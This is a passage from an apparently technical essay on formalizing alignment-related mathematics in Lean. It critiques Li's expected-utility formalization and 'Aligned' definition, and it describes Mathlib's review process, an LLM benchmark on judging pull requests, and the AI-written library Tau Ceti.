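The duplicated work seems to have taken little effort, since a non-expert could do it with AI help. It also creates little extra reading, because Zhang's formal statement uses only Mathlib's terms. Duplicate definitions cause more trouble. For example, Zhang defines a class of stochastic vectors (lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1), although Mathlib already has the set of all such lists as `stdSimplex`. Anyone who combines Zhang's results with other work has to translate between the two definitions.

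Eric Vergo, a third person in the same forum discussion, had a bigger problem. He described a small neural network written in Lean, with three theorems about its training that relied on seven unproved axioms. He hoped to replace three or four of the axioms with theorems from *ArtificialTheorems*, but could not combine the projects because his code depended on a package that required Lean 4.20.1, while *ArtificialTheorems* needed 4.23.0. Adding the theorems to Mathlib in January would not have helped him immediately, because his project would still have used an older Mathlib. It would have helped later, because he would only have had to keep up with Mathlib, without waiting for a second project to move to the same version.

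Other results in this area have also been formalized more than once. Zhang reports that different groups formalized Dvoretzky's theorem, an older tool for the same purpose, in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle. FormalSLT and *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* both cover VC dimension. FormalSLT also covers Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of rules fits random noise, which a separate Lean project had already covered.

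GasStationManager prefers making scattered work easier to trust over collecting it in one place. GasStationManager's blog post *Updates* describes *VibeRegistry*, a list of separate Lean projects made with AI. The registry keeps theorem statements apart from their proofs, lets human experts approve the statements, and uses two programs to check that the proofs match them. GasStationManager admits that things could get messy without common definitions, but hopes that AI models will cope. Such a registry could make existing proofs easier to find, but it would not have solved Vergo's version problem.

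### What has reached Mathlib

None of the four libraries appears to have contributed anything to Mathlib yet. Zhang's is the most clearly prepared to do so. Zhang explains in *RL Theory in Lean* that the files follow Mathlib's structure so that people can easily move parts of the library there. For instance, the Robbins–Siegmund theorem is in a file on the convergence of martingales. The project page does not mention any part that has moved.

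Freer planned to upstream parts of the de Finetti project and had begun talking to some of Mathlib's probability maintainers in January 2026. A search found no merged contributions from the project. Freer acknowledged that some of the code could make better use of what Mathlib already has. In a talk in June, Freer (2026) proposed judging AI-assisted formalization partly by whether it reuses Mathlib instead of reinventing it. All 60 of FormalSLT's merged pull requests went into its own repository.

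Other projects can reuse a library that isn't part of Mathlib. *formal-mathfin* builds on a separate Lean package about Brownian motion, the continuous random movement that underlies many price models, and Freer saw possible uses for that package too. Still, the clearest cases of reuse involve work inside Mathlib. Zhang relied on its Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, and Freer on its theory of martingales.

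For infra-Bayesianism, this suggests preparing existing probability proofs for Mathlib. People outside alignment are already proving new theorems in probability quickly, so alignment researchers would add little by proving more, but fewer people seem to be preparing the existing proofs. Zhang's 1,000-line proof of a formula for conditional expectation would be a good candidate, generalized to cover environments with a memory as well.

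## The expected-utility theorem, formalized for alignment

With finitely many outcomes, proving von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes only finite sums and basic facts about real numbers from a mathematical library. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the theorem in Lean and presented it as a foundation for AI alignment. The theorem is standard economics, and its connection to alignment comes from a few definitions that Li added.

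### Four axioms

A lottery assigns a probability to each of finitely many outcomes. In Li's example, the outcomes are holidays in Paris, Rome and a remote village. Playing the lottery αp + (1 − α)r means playing lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise.

The theorem concerns someone's preferences between lotteries. Let p ≽ q mean that p is at least as good as q. If q ≽ p holds too, the person is indifferent, and if it doesn't, p is strictly better, written p ≻ q. In their usual form, the axioms are:

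- Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and another is strictly worse. Both mixtures give p and r some probability.
- Independence: if α is above 0 and at most 1, then p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

The theorem states that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms has a utility function u on outcomes such that

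p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

Each sum is a lottery's expected utility. Any other utility function that represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, with a above 0.

### The proof with three holidays

Suppose someone prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to the village.

1. Give the best outcome, Paris, utility 1 and the worst, the village, utility 0.
2. Consider mixtures of Paris and the village. By independence, a higher chance of Paris always makes the mixture better. Let α be the boundary between chances at which the mixture beats Rome and lower chances at which it does not. If the mixture at α itself beat Rome, continuity would give a mixture with a lower chance of Paris that still beat Rome. If it were worse than Rome, continuity would give one with a higher chance of Paris that was still worse. Both contradict the choice of α, so the person is indifferent between this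 mixture and Rome. Suppose α is 0.7. Then Rome has utility 0.7.
3. Take a lottery with a 30% chance of Paris, 50% of Rome and 20% of the village. By independence, one can replace Rome with the equivalent mixture. The chance of Paris becomes 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, and the chance of the village becomes 0.35.
4. The number 0.65 is also the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery reduces in this way to a mixture of Paris and the village, with its expected utility as the chance of Paris. The person therefore prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Rome for certain, at 0.7, beats the lottery in step 3.

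Any other utility function must also put Rome 70% of the way from the village to Paris. For example, 4u + 1 gives Paris 5, Rome 3.8 and the village 1. Li's text gives Rome 3.5, a harmless error in a sentence that Lean did not check.

### An axiom that rules out every preference

Li's continuity axiom differs slightly from the usual one. It assumes p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, so q may equal p. The axiom then requires a mixture of p and r that is strictly better than p. For example, someone who preferred Paris to the village would need a gamble between the two that was better than Paris. But independence implies that every such mixture is strictly worse than p, as Li also proves.

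The axioms as printed therefore contradict each other if a person strictly prefers any lottery to another, so only someone who is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies them. The theorem is still true, because a utility of 0 for every outcome represents total indifference. Lean would therefore accept a valid proof of it, even though the theorem doesn't apply to anyone of interest.

Li presents this version of continuity as more precise than the classical one, partly because it avoids trivial mixtures at the boundary. But it fails at the boundary, and the existence proof applies it to every outcome, including the best one, which no mixture should beat. With the usual axiom, Li would have had to treat the best and worst outcomes separately.

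Much of the work would still hold after a correction. The proof that utility functions are unique does not use continuity, and neither does a proof that the classical independence axiom follows from Li's version, which has separate rules for strict preference and indifference. The existence proof also looks repairable, although the paper's appendix follows the Lean code only through steps 1 and 2 above and outlines the rest in ordinary mathematics.

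Li reports checking that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but prints a proof only for independence. The same simple check for continuity would have revealed the mistake. It fails when Paris has utility 1 and the village has utility 0, because no mixture of the two has an expected utility above 1.

### The Isabelle version from 2018

Parsert and Kaliszyk, at the University of Innsbruck, had formalized the theorem in Isabelle seven years earlier. Their proof, presented in *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory*, has almost 2,400 lines and more than 120 lemmas. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs published the code in July 2018 as *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. Li does not cite this work.

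Parsert and Kaliszyk prove that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they have an expected-utility representation. The direction from representation to axioms is easier and less famous, but proving it guards against axioms that are too strong. They could not have proved that direction with Li's continuity axiom.

The source file, Parsert's *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, defines continuity differently. If p ≽ q ≽ r, then some mixture of p and r, with a weight on p from 0 to 1 inclusive, is exactly as good as q. When q equals p, a weight of 1 works.

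Parsert and Kaliszyk's proof also differs in that it assigns values to lotteries first, rather than to outcomes. A lottery's value is the probability p that makes it exactly as good as a mixture giving the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. They then prove that this value is linear, meaning that a mixture's value is the weighted average of its parts' values. A lottery's value is therefore the expected utility of its outcomes.

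Readers can learn a little about the theorem's structure from the Isabelle version. Parsert and Kaliszyk found that many intermediate results do not need all the usual assumptions, so they introduced each assumption only where a proof required it. Parsert also points out a lemma that he says the literature never mentions. The independence axiom, as usually written, covers replacing the first part of a mixture, and the lemma covers replacing the second part, which needs a short proof.

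General libraries also helped here. Parsert and Kaliszyk used Isabelle's existing theory of probability distributions. Li defined lotteries from scratch, although a lottery over a finite set is an element of Mathlib's `stdSimplex`. Zhang's reinforcement-learning library also duplicated `stdSimplex`.

Parsert and Kaliszyk wanted a foundation for game theory and economics and did not mention alignment. Alignment researchers can reasonably expect people in other fields to formalize a theorem this widely used. Someone who needed it in Lean could start from the Isabelle definitions, which have already been tested by proving the theorem in both directions.

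### Li's definition of an aligned AI

The part of Li's paper that is specific to alignment is a Lean structure, a list of data and conditions that an object must have. In simplified form, with shorter names:

```
structure Aligned (X) (catastrophic : X → Prop)
    extends PrefRel X where
  human      : Lottery X → Lottery X → Prop
  deference  : ∀ p q, (∀ r, human p r → human q r) → pref p q
  safety     : ∀ p x, catastrophic x → p x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
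  utility    : X → Real
  represents : ∀ p q, pref p q ↔ EU p utility ≥ EU q utility
```

`PrefRel` contains the AI's preferences, written `pref`, and the axioms they must satisfy. `human` is a relation between lotteries that stands for people's preferences and need not satisfy any axioms. The last two fields are a utility function for the AI and the requirement that this function represent the AI's preferences.

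The structure inherits the faulty continuity axiom, so an AI can meet the definition only if it is indifferent between all lotteries, and therefore between a catastrophe and any other outcome. Correcting the axiom would expose two further problems.

One is in `deference`, the condition meant to make the AI respect human preferences. Li's appendix explains it correctly in words: the AI should prefer p to q if people like p better than every lottery they consider worse than q. The code swaps p and q in the part about people. Suppose people prefer a cure to a pandemic, and their preferences are consistent. Whenever they prefer the pandemic to some lottery r, they also prefer the cure to r. The code then requires the AI to consider the pandemic at least as good as the cure. If people's preferences followed a utility function, the AI would have to have exactly the opposite preferences or be indifferent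 between all lotteries.

The other problem is in `safety`, which requires that for every lottery with some chance of a catastrophe, the AI must judge some lottery to be at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so the condition excludes nothing, though Li writes in the appendix that it ensures the AI avoids such risks.

Requiring a strictly better lottery would rule out only AIs that have a catastrophe among their favourite outcomes. An AI that gave a flourishing world utility 1, a catastrophe 0.9 and harmless stagnation 0 would still satisfy the condition, although it would choose a guaranteed catastrophe over stagnation.

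No theorem printed in the paper uses the structure. Li mentions a theorem that connects the structure to reward learning, but neither states nor proves it. Even the expected-utility theorem is not used, because the structure requires a utility function to be supplied instead of deriving one from the axioms.

### Reward learning and a false axiom

Li also formalizes an AI that learns a reward model from people's choices between lotteries. The code declares as an axiom that if a model fits a non-empty set of comparisons without direct contradictions, the model's preferences are complete and transitive.

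The axiom is false as printed. A model consists of a utility function and a preference relation, and the relation follows the utility function only by default. A user can replace the default with a relation that holds between two lotteries and nowhere else. This model fits a data set containing just that comparison, but its preferences are incomplete. Because this contradicts the axiom, anyone who built on this part of the code could prove any statement, though `#print axioms` would show that the proof used the axiom.

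If models always had to use the default, no axiom would be needed. Expected utilities are real numbers, and the usual order on real numbers is complete and transitive, so a proof would take a few lines.

Other parts are placeholders, as Li acknowledges in the comments. The function that should compute a utility function from preferences returns 0 for every outcome. In the accompanying example about stocks, every lottery is defined as at least as good as every other. A comment lists 0.85 for Apple and 0.72 for Microsoft as output, but this code could not produce those values.

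### A correct proof and a relevant one

A Lean-checked proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. Its value to alignment depends on what those definitions model. Li's paper describes its definitions as giving machine-checked guarantees about alignment, but Lean checked only that they were well formed. A structure called `Aligned` can pass that check without anything being proved about AI systems.

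A definition can match its author's intention and still be a poor model. If someone corrected the order of p and q in `deference`, and people's preferences followed a utility function, the AI would have to share that function or be totally indifferent. But Li rightly allows for people whose preferences are incomplete or inconsistent, and in those cases the corrected condition gives strange results. If people have never compared a lottery with anything, they do not prefer it to anything, so the condition makes the AI rank it at the bottom. Even with better definitions, researchers would need evidence about people and AI systems to determine how to find out what people prefer, and whether a trained AI system has stable preferences between lotteries at all.

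A reader interested in alignment therefore learns very little from the Lean version beyond what is in the informal theorem. The informal forum post *Math appendix for: "Why you must maximize expected utility"* goes further, giving exact statements and proofs of related results without the continuity axiom, though its author does not expect them to be new.

The continuity axiom matters most for Li's safety condition. Suppose an AI prefers any lottery without a chance of catastrophe to any lottery with one, however small. If it also prefers one safe outcome p to another safe outcome q, it violates the usual continuity axiom, because no mixture of p and a catastrophe can be preferred to q. An AI that refuses every risk of catastrophe therefore cannot have preferences of the kind the theorem describes, unless it is indifferent between all safe outcomes. This is easy to prove on paper. Anyone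 who stated the safety condition in this stronger form and tried to satisfy it together with the axioms would have found the conflict.

### The case for exact definitions

Li hopes that others will extend the formalization and build verified decision systems on it. The best argument for this is that exact definitions let people find and correct mistakes. Anyone who knows a little logic can see that the formal condition for "the AI avoids catastrophic outcomes" excludes nothing, whereas nobody can refute the phrase itself. The corrections to the axioms and to `deference` are small, and a corrected version could support real theorems, such as one showing that continuity conflicts with refusing all risk. Later researchers could also replace one condition without starting again.

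But this benefit depends on someone testing the definitions, which Lean does not require. Two good tests would have been proving that an ordinary utility maximizer satisfies the axioms, and constructing one AI with some strict preferences that meets the definition of alignment and another that fails it.

Li has since worked in a way that makes such mistakes easier to find. In *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) formalized a theory of decisions under uncertainty for economics. They state unproved steps as named assumptions in their theorems instead of declaring them as axioms, and they print the axioms on which their main theorems depend. They also describe a definition that was too strong because it required one fixed difference in utility to equal any number one might choose. They noticed the problem when they tried the definition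 on a simple example.

This later work provides little evidence that the 2025 definitions are a useful foundation, because it uses its own definition of lotteries, as non-empty lists of prizes, and is about economics rather than alignment.

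## Mathlib: what a contribution costs

Freer's work on conditional expectation and Lyu and Li's proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem are general mathematics that alignment theory could use, but both seem to remain in their authors' repositories. To get such work into Mathlib, someone has to generalize it, split it into small pieces, and revise each piece until Mathlib's reviewers approve it. In return, Mathlib's contributors keep it working.

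### Making a proof general

Brouwer's theorem was fully proved in Lean years ago but is still not in Mathlib. In August 2022, Murphy (2022), in *Singular homology of the sphere*, announced an important calculation for his proof and promised to start sending pull requests once he finished the theorem. He finished the proof, but it stopped compiling before it reached Mathlib. In the discussion that Tan started in 2023, Yaël Dillies thought a proof from Sperner's lemma, a result about finite labelled grids, would not be hard to complete, but had no time to work on it.

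Lyu and Li's newer proof covers simplices and products of simplices. Mathlib's reviewers would probably want a theorem that covers more sets. The version on Lean's challenge page is, with shorter names:

```
theorem brouwer_fixed_point {d : ℕ} {K : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d))}
    (compact : IsCompact K) (convex : Convex ℝ K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (f : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d) → EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d))
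    (continuous : ContinuousOn f K) (maps : MapsTo f K K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, f x = x
```

Here K can be any non-empty, compact and convex set in d-dimensional space, and f is a continuous map that sends every point of K to a point of K. This follows from the theorem for simplices:

1. Choose a simplex S large enough to contain K.
2. For each point x in S, let r(x) be the point of K nearest to x. There is exactly one, because K is compact and convex, and it depends continuously on x.
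3. Applying r and then f gives a continuous map from S to itself, so the theorem for simplices provides a point x with f(r(x)) = x.
4. All values of f on K lie in K, so x is in K. The nearest point of K to x is then x itself, so r(x) = x and therefore f(x) = x.

Reviewers could reasonably ask for a more general theorem. `EuclideanSpace` is a specific type in Mathlib, and someone formalizing logical induction would probably write the day's prices as an ordinary list of real numbers, which is a different type. A theorem about all finite-dimensional normed spaces would cover both.

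The proof also has to use Mathlib's definitions. In the discussion that metakuntyyy started, Murphy explained that his definition of the standard simplex differed from Mathlib's. He had planned to change Mathlib's definition to match his. Yury Kudryashov added that Mathlib already contained some of the project's facts, under other names or in terms of other definitions. Anyone contributing the proof would first have had to find and remove these overlaps.

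Alignment researchers may not need all this generality. For example, infra-Bayesianism uses the Hausdorff metric to measure the distance between credal sets. A related request, listed in March 2026 on the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue*, extends the result that the space of compact sets is complete from metric spaces to uniform spaces, where points can be close without a numerical distance between them. Complete means that a sequence of sets that get ever closer to one another has a limit. Infra-Bayesianism has a numerical distance, so the older version would be enough.

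### Small requests and several rounds

According to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, contributors should divide large changes into small, self-contained requests. Maintainers and reviewers often look first at requests with the label "easy", which generally excludes anything over 25 lines. At 200 lines each, Lyu and Li's project would make about 24 requests. Each request goes through these steps:

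1. Automatic checks compile Mathlib with the change and run linters, programs that look for bad style and fragile code.
2. Someone reads the code and comments on it. The author revises it and returns it to the queue, possibly several times.
3. An experienced reviewer may recommend it to the maintainers.
4. A maintainer accepts it.
5. A program called bors tests the change together with the latest version of Mathlib, and merges it if nothing breaks.

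Lean has already checked the proofs, so reviewers mostly judge how well the code fits the library. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Growing Mathlib* that there are usually several ways to design a definition, some much easier to use than others. Discussing these choices can take a long time. One request in their paper, for 696 lines about free monads (a way to represent programs), was still open after 66 days in review, with 146 comments and two approvals.

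Waiting times add up when requests depend on one another, because a request stays off the queue until the ones it depends on are in Mathlib. Lyu and Li's proof for simplices needs Scarf's theorem, and the general version needs the proof for simplices. If the longest chain has five requests, and each goes through two rounds of review that take two weeks apiece, the author would wait 20 weeks, plus time for revisions. A request also leaves the queue if someone else's change conflicts with it, until its author resolves the conflict.

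### Too few reviewers

Mathlib was short of reviewers before the recent wave of AI-written code. In *PSA*, Commelin (July 2022) told contributors that the review queue had grown sharply within weeks and that neglected requests were causing stress. Since then, the library has grown faster than the group that reviews it. The first column below comes from Rothgang's (2025) slides, *Growing mathlib*, and the second from his later introduction to the library.

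| | October 2025 | August 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 230,000 | 285,000 | 24% |
| Contributors | 650 | 770 | 18% |
| Reviewers, including maintainers | 53 | 60 | 13% |
| Maintainers | 26 | 28 | 8% |

Reviewers who are not maintainers do part of the work. Of the 4,986 merged requests Rothgang counted, 1,659 had a reviewer's recommendation before a maintainer accepted them.

Published figures for the queue differ because some cover all open requests and others only those waiting for review. Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 open requests, and in September 2025 the Lean community reported just under 2,000. Many of these were not ready for review, for example because their authors still had to respond to comments. In its roadmap for October 2025 to September 2026, the Mathlib Initiative, a program that supports Mathlib's growth, counted about 300 requests waiting for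 review, with a median wait of around two weeks. It called the review queue the main constraint on Mathlib's growth.

The Initiative planned to hire research mathematicians as professional editors, who would sort requests, do first reviews and find suitable experts. It aimed to answer contributors within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026. Each round starts when the author submits or resubmits a request, so a request that needs three rounds could meet the target every time and still spend almost three weeks waiting. The Initiative also promised quarterly reports on response times, but a search found none that shows whether it met the target.

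The Lean community's *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* already helps reviewers find neglected requests. It lists the total time each request has spent in review, because the "last updated" date on GitHub, the website where people develop Mathlib, changes even when a bystander comments. The dashboard also has separate pages for requests that only need a maintainer's approval and for those whose authors want help.

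Anyone can review a pull request, although the Lean community notes that many people think only maintainers can. Someone in alignment who understands fixed-point theorems could therefore help review the open pull request for Brouwer's theorem. This would probably take much less time than writing another proof, and it would shorten the queue instead of adding to it.

### How well language models judge requests

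AI models could relieve the shortage if they could tell which pull requests are ready. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) used Mathlib's history to test whether models can do this. Zhang also wrote the reinforcement-learning library in Lean.

The dataset started from 33,444 pull requests closed by 5 April 2026, with snapshots of the code taken at different stages. A snapshot counts as ready if it is the version that entered Mathlib, and as not ready if it compiled but the author later revised it, or if it was the last version of a request that nobody merged. There are 11,409 ready snapshots and 4,486 that are not ready. All of them compile, so a model cannot succeed just by finding code that Lean rejects.

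The models had to answer "ready", "not ready" or "uncertain", without seeing any reviewers' comments. In the first stage, they saw the changed code, its surroundings and a summary of Mathlib's style rules. The second stage added the results of automatic checks, and the third added the request's title and description. Two coding agents could also search a copy of Mathlib. They judged 500 snapshots of each kind, while the other models judged the full set. The results for the third stage were:

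| System | Ready snapshots it recognized | Others it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% |

Calling every snapshot ready would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, an average of 50%. Codex averaged 52%. Claude Code did worse, partly because it gave no usable answer for 44% of the snapshots, often after running out of time. Two other models, trained to write Lean proofs, rarely answered in the required form.

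The agents' numerical scores are a little more informative than their verdicts. When both answers were usable, Claude Code scored a ready snapshot above an unready one about 66% of the time and Codex about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, the models without access to the library compared an early version of a request with the version that Mathlib accepted. DeepSeek preferred the accepted version 51% of the time and Qwen 49%, so neither could tell which was better.

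The task may be hard for people too, because an early version counts as not ready even if its author later made only a small change, and some authors abandon a pull request for reasons unrelated to the code. Xie and colleagues did not test human experts on the same material, so it is unclear how much better a good reviewer would do. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested. Still, the results give alignment researchers no reason to expect that AI review will soon save them from waiting for a human reviewer.

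### Contributions written by AI

Mathlib allows contributions written with AI. The Lean community asks authors to explain which AI tools they used and how, and to submit only code that they understand and can vouch for. It warns that, as of March 2026, AI-written code falls far short of Mathlib's standards for generality, fit with the rest of the library and ease of upkeep. The community believes that bringing the code up to standard requires people to understand Lean and write some of the code by hand. Without that effort, a contribution makes more work for the maintainers than it is worth.

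Because of these rules, general library work takes more effort than the recent speed of AI provers suggests. Duclaux and colleagues and the project on trust between logical inductors could publish their mostly AI-written code in separate repositories without further editing, but they could not submit it to Mathlib until someone had studied and probably rewritten it.

Xie and colleagues describe MathlibLemma, an AI system that finds and proves small lemmas that mathematicians take for granted but Mathlib lacks. Mathlib has accepted some of its results after human review. Small lemmas about conditional expectation, which gave Zhang so much trouble, might suit this approach better than a large new theory. A large theory could go into the AI-written library Tau Ceti instead, without taking up the time of Mathlib's reviewers.

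### Would alignment definitions qualify?

Small corrections and single lemmas in existing theories are almost always welcome in Mathlib. For a new theory, the Lean community asks contributors to consider whether mathematics departments teach or study the subject, and whether Mathlib's maintainers are interested in it. Without an interested maintainer, nobody may be able to look after the code. Applied to the material in alignment theory, these questions suggest roughly the following:

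| Material | Suitable for Mathlib? |
|---|---|
| Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems | Yes |
| Closed, convex sets of probability distributions | Probably |
| The expected-utility theorem | Perhaps, in a general form |
| Polynomial-time computation | Doubtful |
| Logical inductors and causal laws | Very unlikely |
| DupocBot and its opponents | Very unlikely |

The expected-utility theorem is a borderline case for Mathlib because it belongs mainly to economics. A version about preferences on any convex set, instead of only on lotteries, would look more like the rest of Mathlib. Polynomial-time computation would probably fit better in CSLib.

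The Lean community recommends a separate repository for work outside the maintainers' expertise, but Mathlib has a regular route for the general parts of such projects. It has specific labels for pull requests from seven of them, including the formalizations of Carleson's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem. None of the seven is about alignment, but an alignment project could also send its general lemmas to Mathlib and keep its own definitions in a separate repository.

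### Who repairs the code

A theorem's author benefits from Mathlib after merging, because Mathlib's contributors constantly rename, move and redesign existing code. Suppose someone gives Brouwer's theorem a new name. They have to update every use of it within Mathlib, and they leave the old name behind with a deprecation marker:

```
@[deprecated (since := "2026-10-01")]
alias brouwer_fixed_point := exists_fixed_point_of_convex
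```

After a rename in Mathlib, outside projects that use the old name still compile for several months, but Lean warns them to switch to the new one. Mathlib treats moved or renamed files similarly. Prototype tools can make many of these replacements automatically.

Refactors, which reorganize existing code, can require harder repairs. Baanen and colleagues describe one that concerned ordered commutative monoids. These are systems, such as the natural numbers with addition, where adding the same thing to both sides of an inequality preserves it. Mathlib used to have a single class for them, `OrderedCommMonoid`, and others for other combinations of algebra and order. Lean searched through all these combinations when it looked for an object's algebraic properties. Yuyang Zhao separated the algebra from the order, so a theorem that once assumed `[OrderedCommMonoid M]` now assumes `[CommMonoid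 M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]`. This made Mathlib compile about 6% faster. Contributors updated the affected theorems in Mathlib, but outside projects that used the old class had to update their own.

Linters reduce repairs by finding fragile proofs early. The command `simp` simplifies a statement with whatever suitable lemmas Mathlib has at the time. If the next command, `rw`, needs an expression in one exact form, a new lemma anywhere in Mathlib can change what `simp` produces and break the proof. One of Mathlib's linters warns about this combination. A prototype linter warns about subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean gives 2 − 3 the value 0, which can make a formal statement mean something its author did not intend. Outside projects, including alignment projects, can use Mathlib's linters without submitting anything to Mathlib.

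Contributors also track technical debt, shortcuts that save time now but add work later. Between 2021 and 2023, they moved Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which cannot read the older code. In the main phase, they converted about a million lines in ten months and left more than 5,000 notes where the translation was unsatisfactory. Three people dealt with over two thirds of these notes in the first quarter of 2025, and about 1,500 remained later that year. A script now reports known debt every week and shows reviewers how each proposed change would affect it. Baanen and colleagues admit this may lead people to neglect problems the script does not measure.

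Murphy announced his first results in Lean 3 a few months before the main phase of Mathlib's move to Lean 4 began. If he had merged the general parts of his proof into Mathlib by then, the community would have converted them along with everything else. Instead, they stayed in Lean 3 with the rest of his project.

| Change | Code in Mathlib | Code in a downstream project |
|---|---|---|
| New name for a theorem | Whoever renames it updates its uses | The project has several months to switch |
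| Redesigned definition | Whoever proposes the change repairs what breaks | The project repairs its own proofs |
| Monthly Lean release | Contributors adapt Mathlib in advance | The project updates itself or keeps the old version |
| Move to Lean 4 | The community converted it | The project's authors had to convert it |

### The price of staying downstream

People who work on Lean expect projects to stop compiling often, though nobody seems to have counted how many have. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman quotes a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a library of AI-written proofs with no human review. At each new version of Lean, the library's managers would delete every file that no longer compiled and hope that AI agents would repair and restore it. The blogger worries that large parts of the library would regularly disappear, and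 would rather replace the broken proofs with `sorry` until an AI model can fix them.

A project can avoid repairs by keeping the versions of Lean and Mathlib it first compiled with. Its theorems remain proved, and anyone with those versions can check them again. In 2024, Murphy thought an older version of his project would still compile this way. This may be all that most readers of Duclaux and colleagues' game theory need.

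Problems start when someone wants to combine the project with newer work. Each project updates its copy of Mathlib at its own pace, so two projects may need different versions, as happened to Eric Vergo with his neural network. The Mathlib Initiative planned common standards and tools to coordinate these updates. A shared alignment library would still need someone to keep it up to date, because researchers would want to use its definition of a logical inductor with the latest results in probability.

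AI agents can probably do most of these repairs with little supervision, since Lean checks whether a repaired proof works. But if an update changes the meaning of a definition used in a theorem's statement, the repaired theorem might compile but mean something slightly different, and a person who knows the theory would have to reread it. An alignment project can limit this work by building its statements from a few definitions of its own and well-established ones from Mathlib.

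## Tau Ceti: a general library written by AI

A person would have to study an AI-written proof of Brouwer's theorem, and probably rewrite much of it, before Mathlib's reviewers would accept it. Tau Ceti, a library that builds on Mathlib, skips this step because AI agents both write and review its code. The Lean FRO (Focused Research Organization), which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating the project with academic and industry groups. The project launched in July 2026, according to Lean's website.

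### How a theorem gets in

People write the roadmaps and the rubrics. A roadmap is a text, sometimes with a little Lean, that sets out the definitions and theorems an area of mathematics needs. Human reviewers have to approve every change to it. The rubrics are instructions for the AI reviewers. According to Tau Ceti's front page, a contribution goes through these steps:

1. An agent picks a roadmap item that nobody else has claimed, writes the Lean code, and opens a pull request with at most 3,000 added lines.
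2. Automatic checks compile the code and run Mathlib's linters.
3. AI reviewers judge the request by separate rubrics, for example for correctness, generality, reuse of existing material and quality of the proofs. They approve it, ask for changes or block it.
4. If necessary, the agent revises the code and asks for another review.
5. As in Mathlib, bors runs a final test and merges the change, provided that an audit also finds no forbidden axioms.

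The rubrics tell the reviewers to look for statements that are vacuous or mean the wrong thing. They also warn about code that only moves a difficulty elsewhere, such as into an assumption.

People contribute by running agents on their own Claude or Codex accounts. By default, each run does any urgent maintenance and reviewing before it starts on new mathematics. People can also report problems in the code, but agents make the repairs.

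Every hour, a program looks for a recent version of Mathlib that Tau Ceti could move to, and agents repair whatever the new version breaks. A theorem in Tau Ceti is therefore maintained much as it would be in Mathlib. Where the two libraries overlap, Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design. The project's organizers do not submit anything to Mathlib, so they don't lengthen its review queue, but Mathlib's contributors are free to adapt Tau Ceti's code.

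### Size and coverage

In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) counted 6.5 million lines in Tau Ceti and 366,101 theorems, definitions and other declarations, excluding those generated by software. By the same count, Mathlib has 2.36 million lines and 254,173 declarations. Tau Ceti is nearly three times as long but has only 44% more declarations. It grew by roughly 1.5 million lines a month between its launch and the census in November 2026. Mathlib took nine years to reach its present length.

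The library's growth follows its roadmaps, which so far cover little of what alignment theory needs. The front page lists universal covers, the Jacobian challenge, reductive algebraic groups, partial differential equations, two kinds of Floer homology, and a topic in number theory. None of these is about fixed points, computability or probability. Work on differential equations may still produce some fixed-point theorems, since mathematicians often use Schauder's theorem to show that a nonlinear equation has a solution.

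Other AI-written libraries are more promising than Tau Ceti for computability and probability. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduced a counterpart to Mathlib for computer science, which had 49,000 lines at the time of the census. CSLib Frontier, an AI-written extension, had 1.8 million lines and is meant to cover all of theoretical computer science. CSLib Frontier is a more natural place than Tau Ceti for the theory of polynomial-time computation that logical induction needs. Rammal and colleagues' 26 textbooks cover some probability, and *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes an AI-assisted formalization of another probability textbook.

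### What counts as foundational

Tau Ceti's organizers want a library of foundational mathematics, meaning roughly what graduate students at a conference on a subject would know. They contrast this with frontier mathematics, roughly the research papers of the last few years and those still to come. If someone registers a credible plan to formalize a frontier result, the organizers will keep that result out of the roadmaps. They will not wait for anyone to finish foundational work, although they make some exceptions for students.

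Brouwer's theorem is clearly foundational. Someone could put it on a roadmap today, even though Lyu and Li have proved it and a pull request to add it to Mathlib is open. Tau Ceti takes only AI-written mathematics, so an agent would have to write the code, but it could follow Lyu and Li's proof and credit them. Judging by length, their proof would fit into two pull requests to Tau Ceti, compared with about 24 to Mathlib. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, on which the existence of reflective oracles depends, should qualify too.

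The advantage of having Brouwer's theorem in Tau Ceti might not last long. Once Mathlib has the theorem, agents will have to change Tau Ceti to use Mathlib's version, and an alignment project that relied on the earlier one may have to change too. The advantage could last for years with Kakutani's theorem, because no one seems close to adding the infinite-dimensional result to Mathlib.

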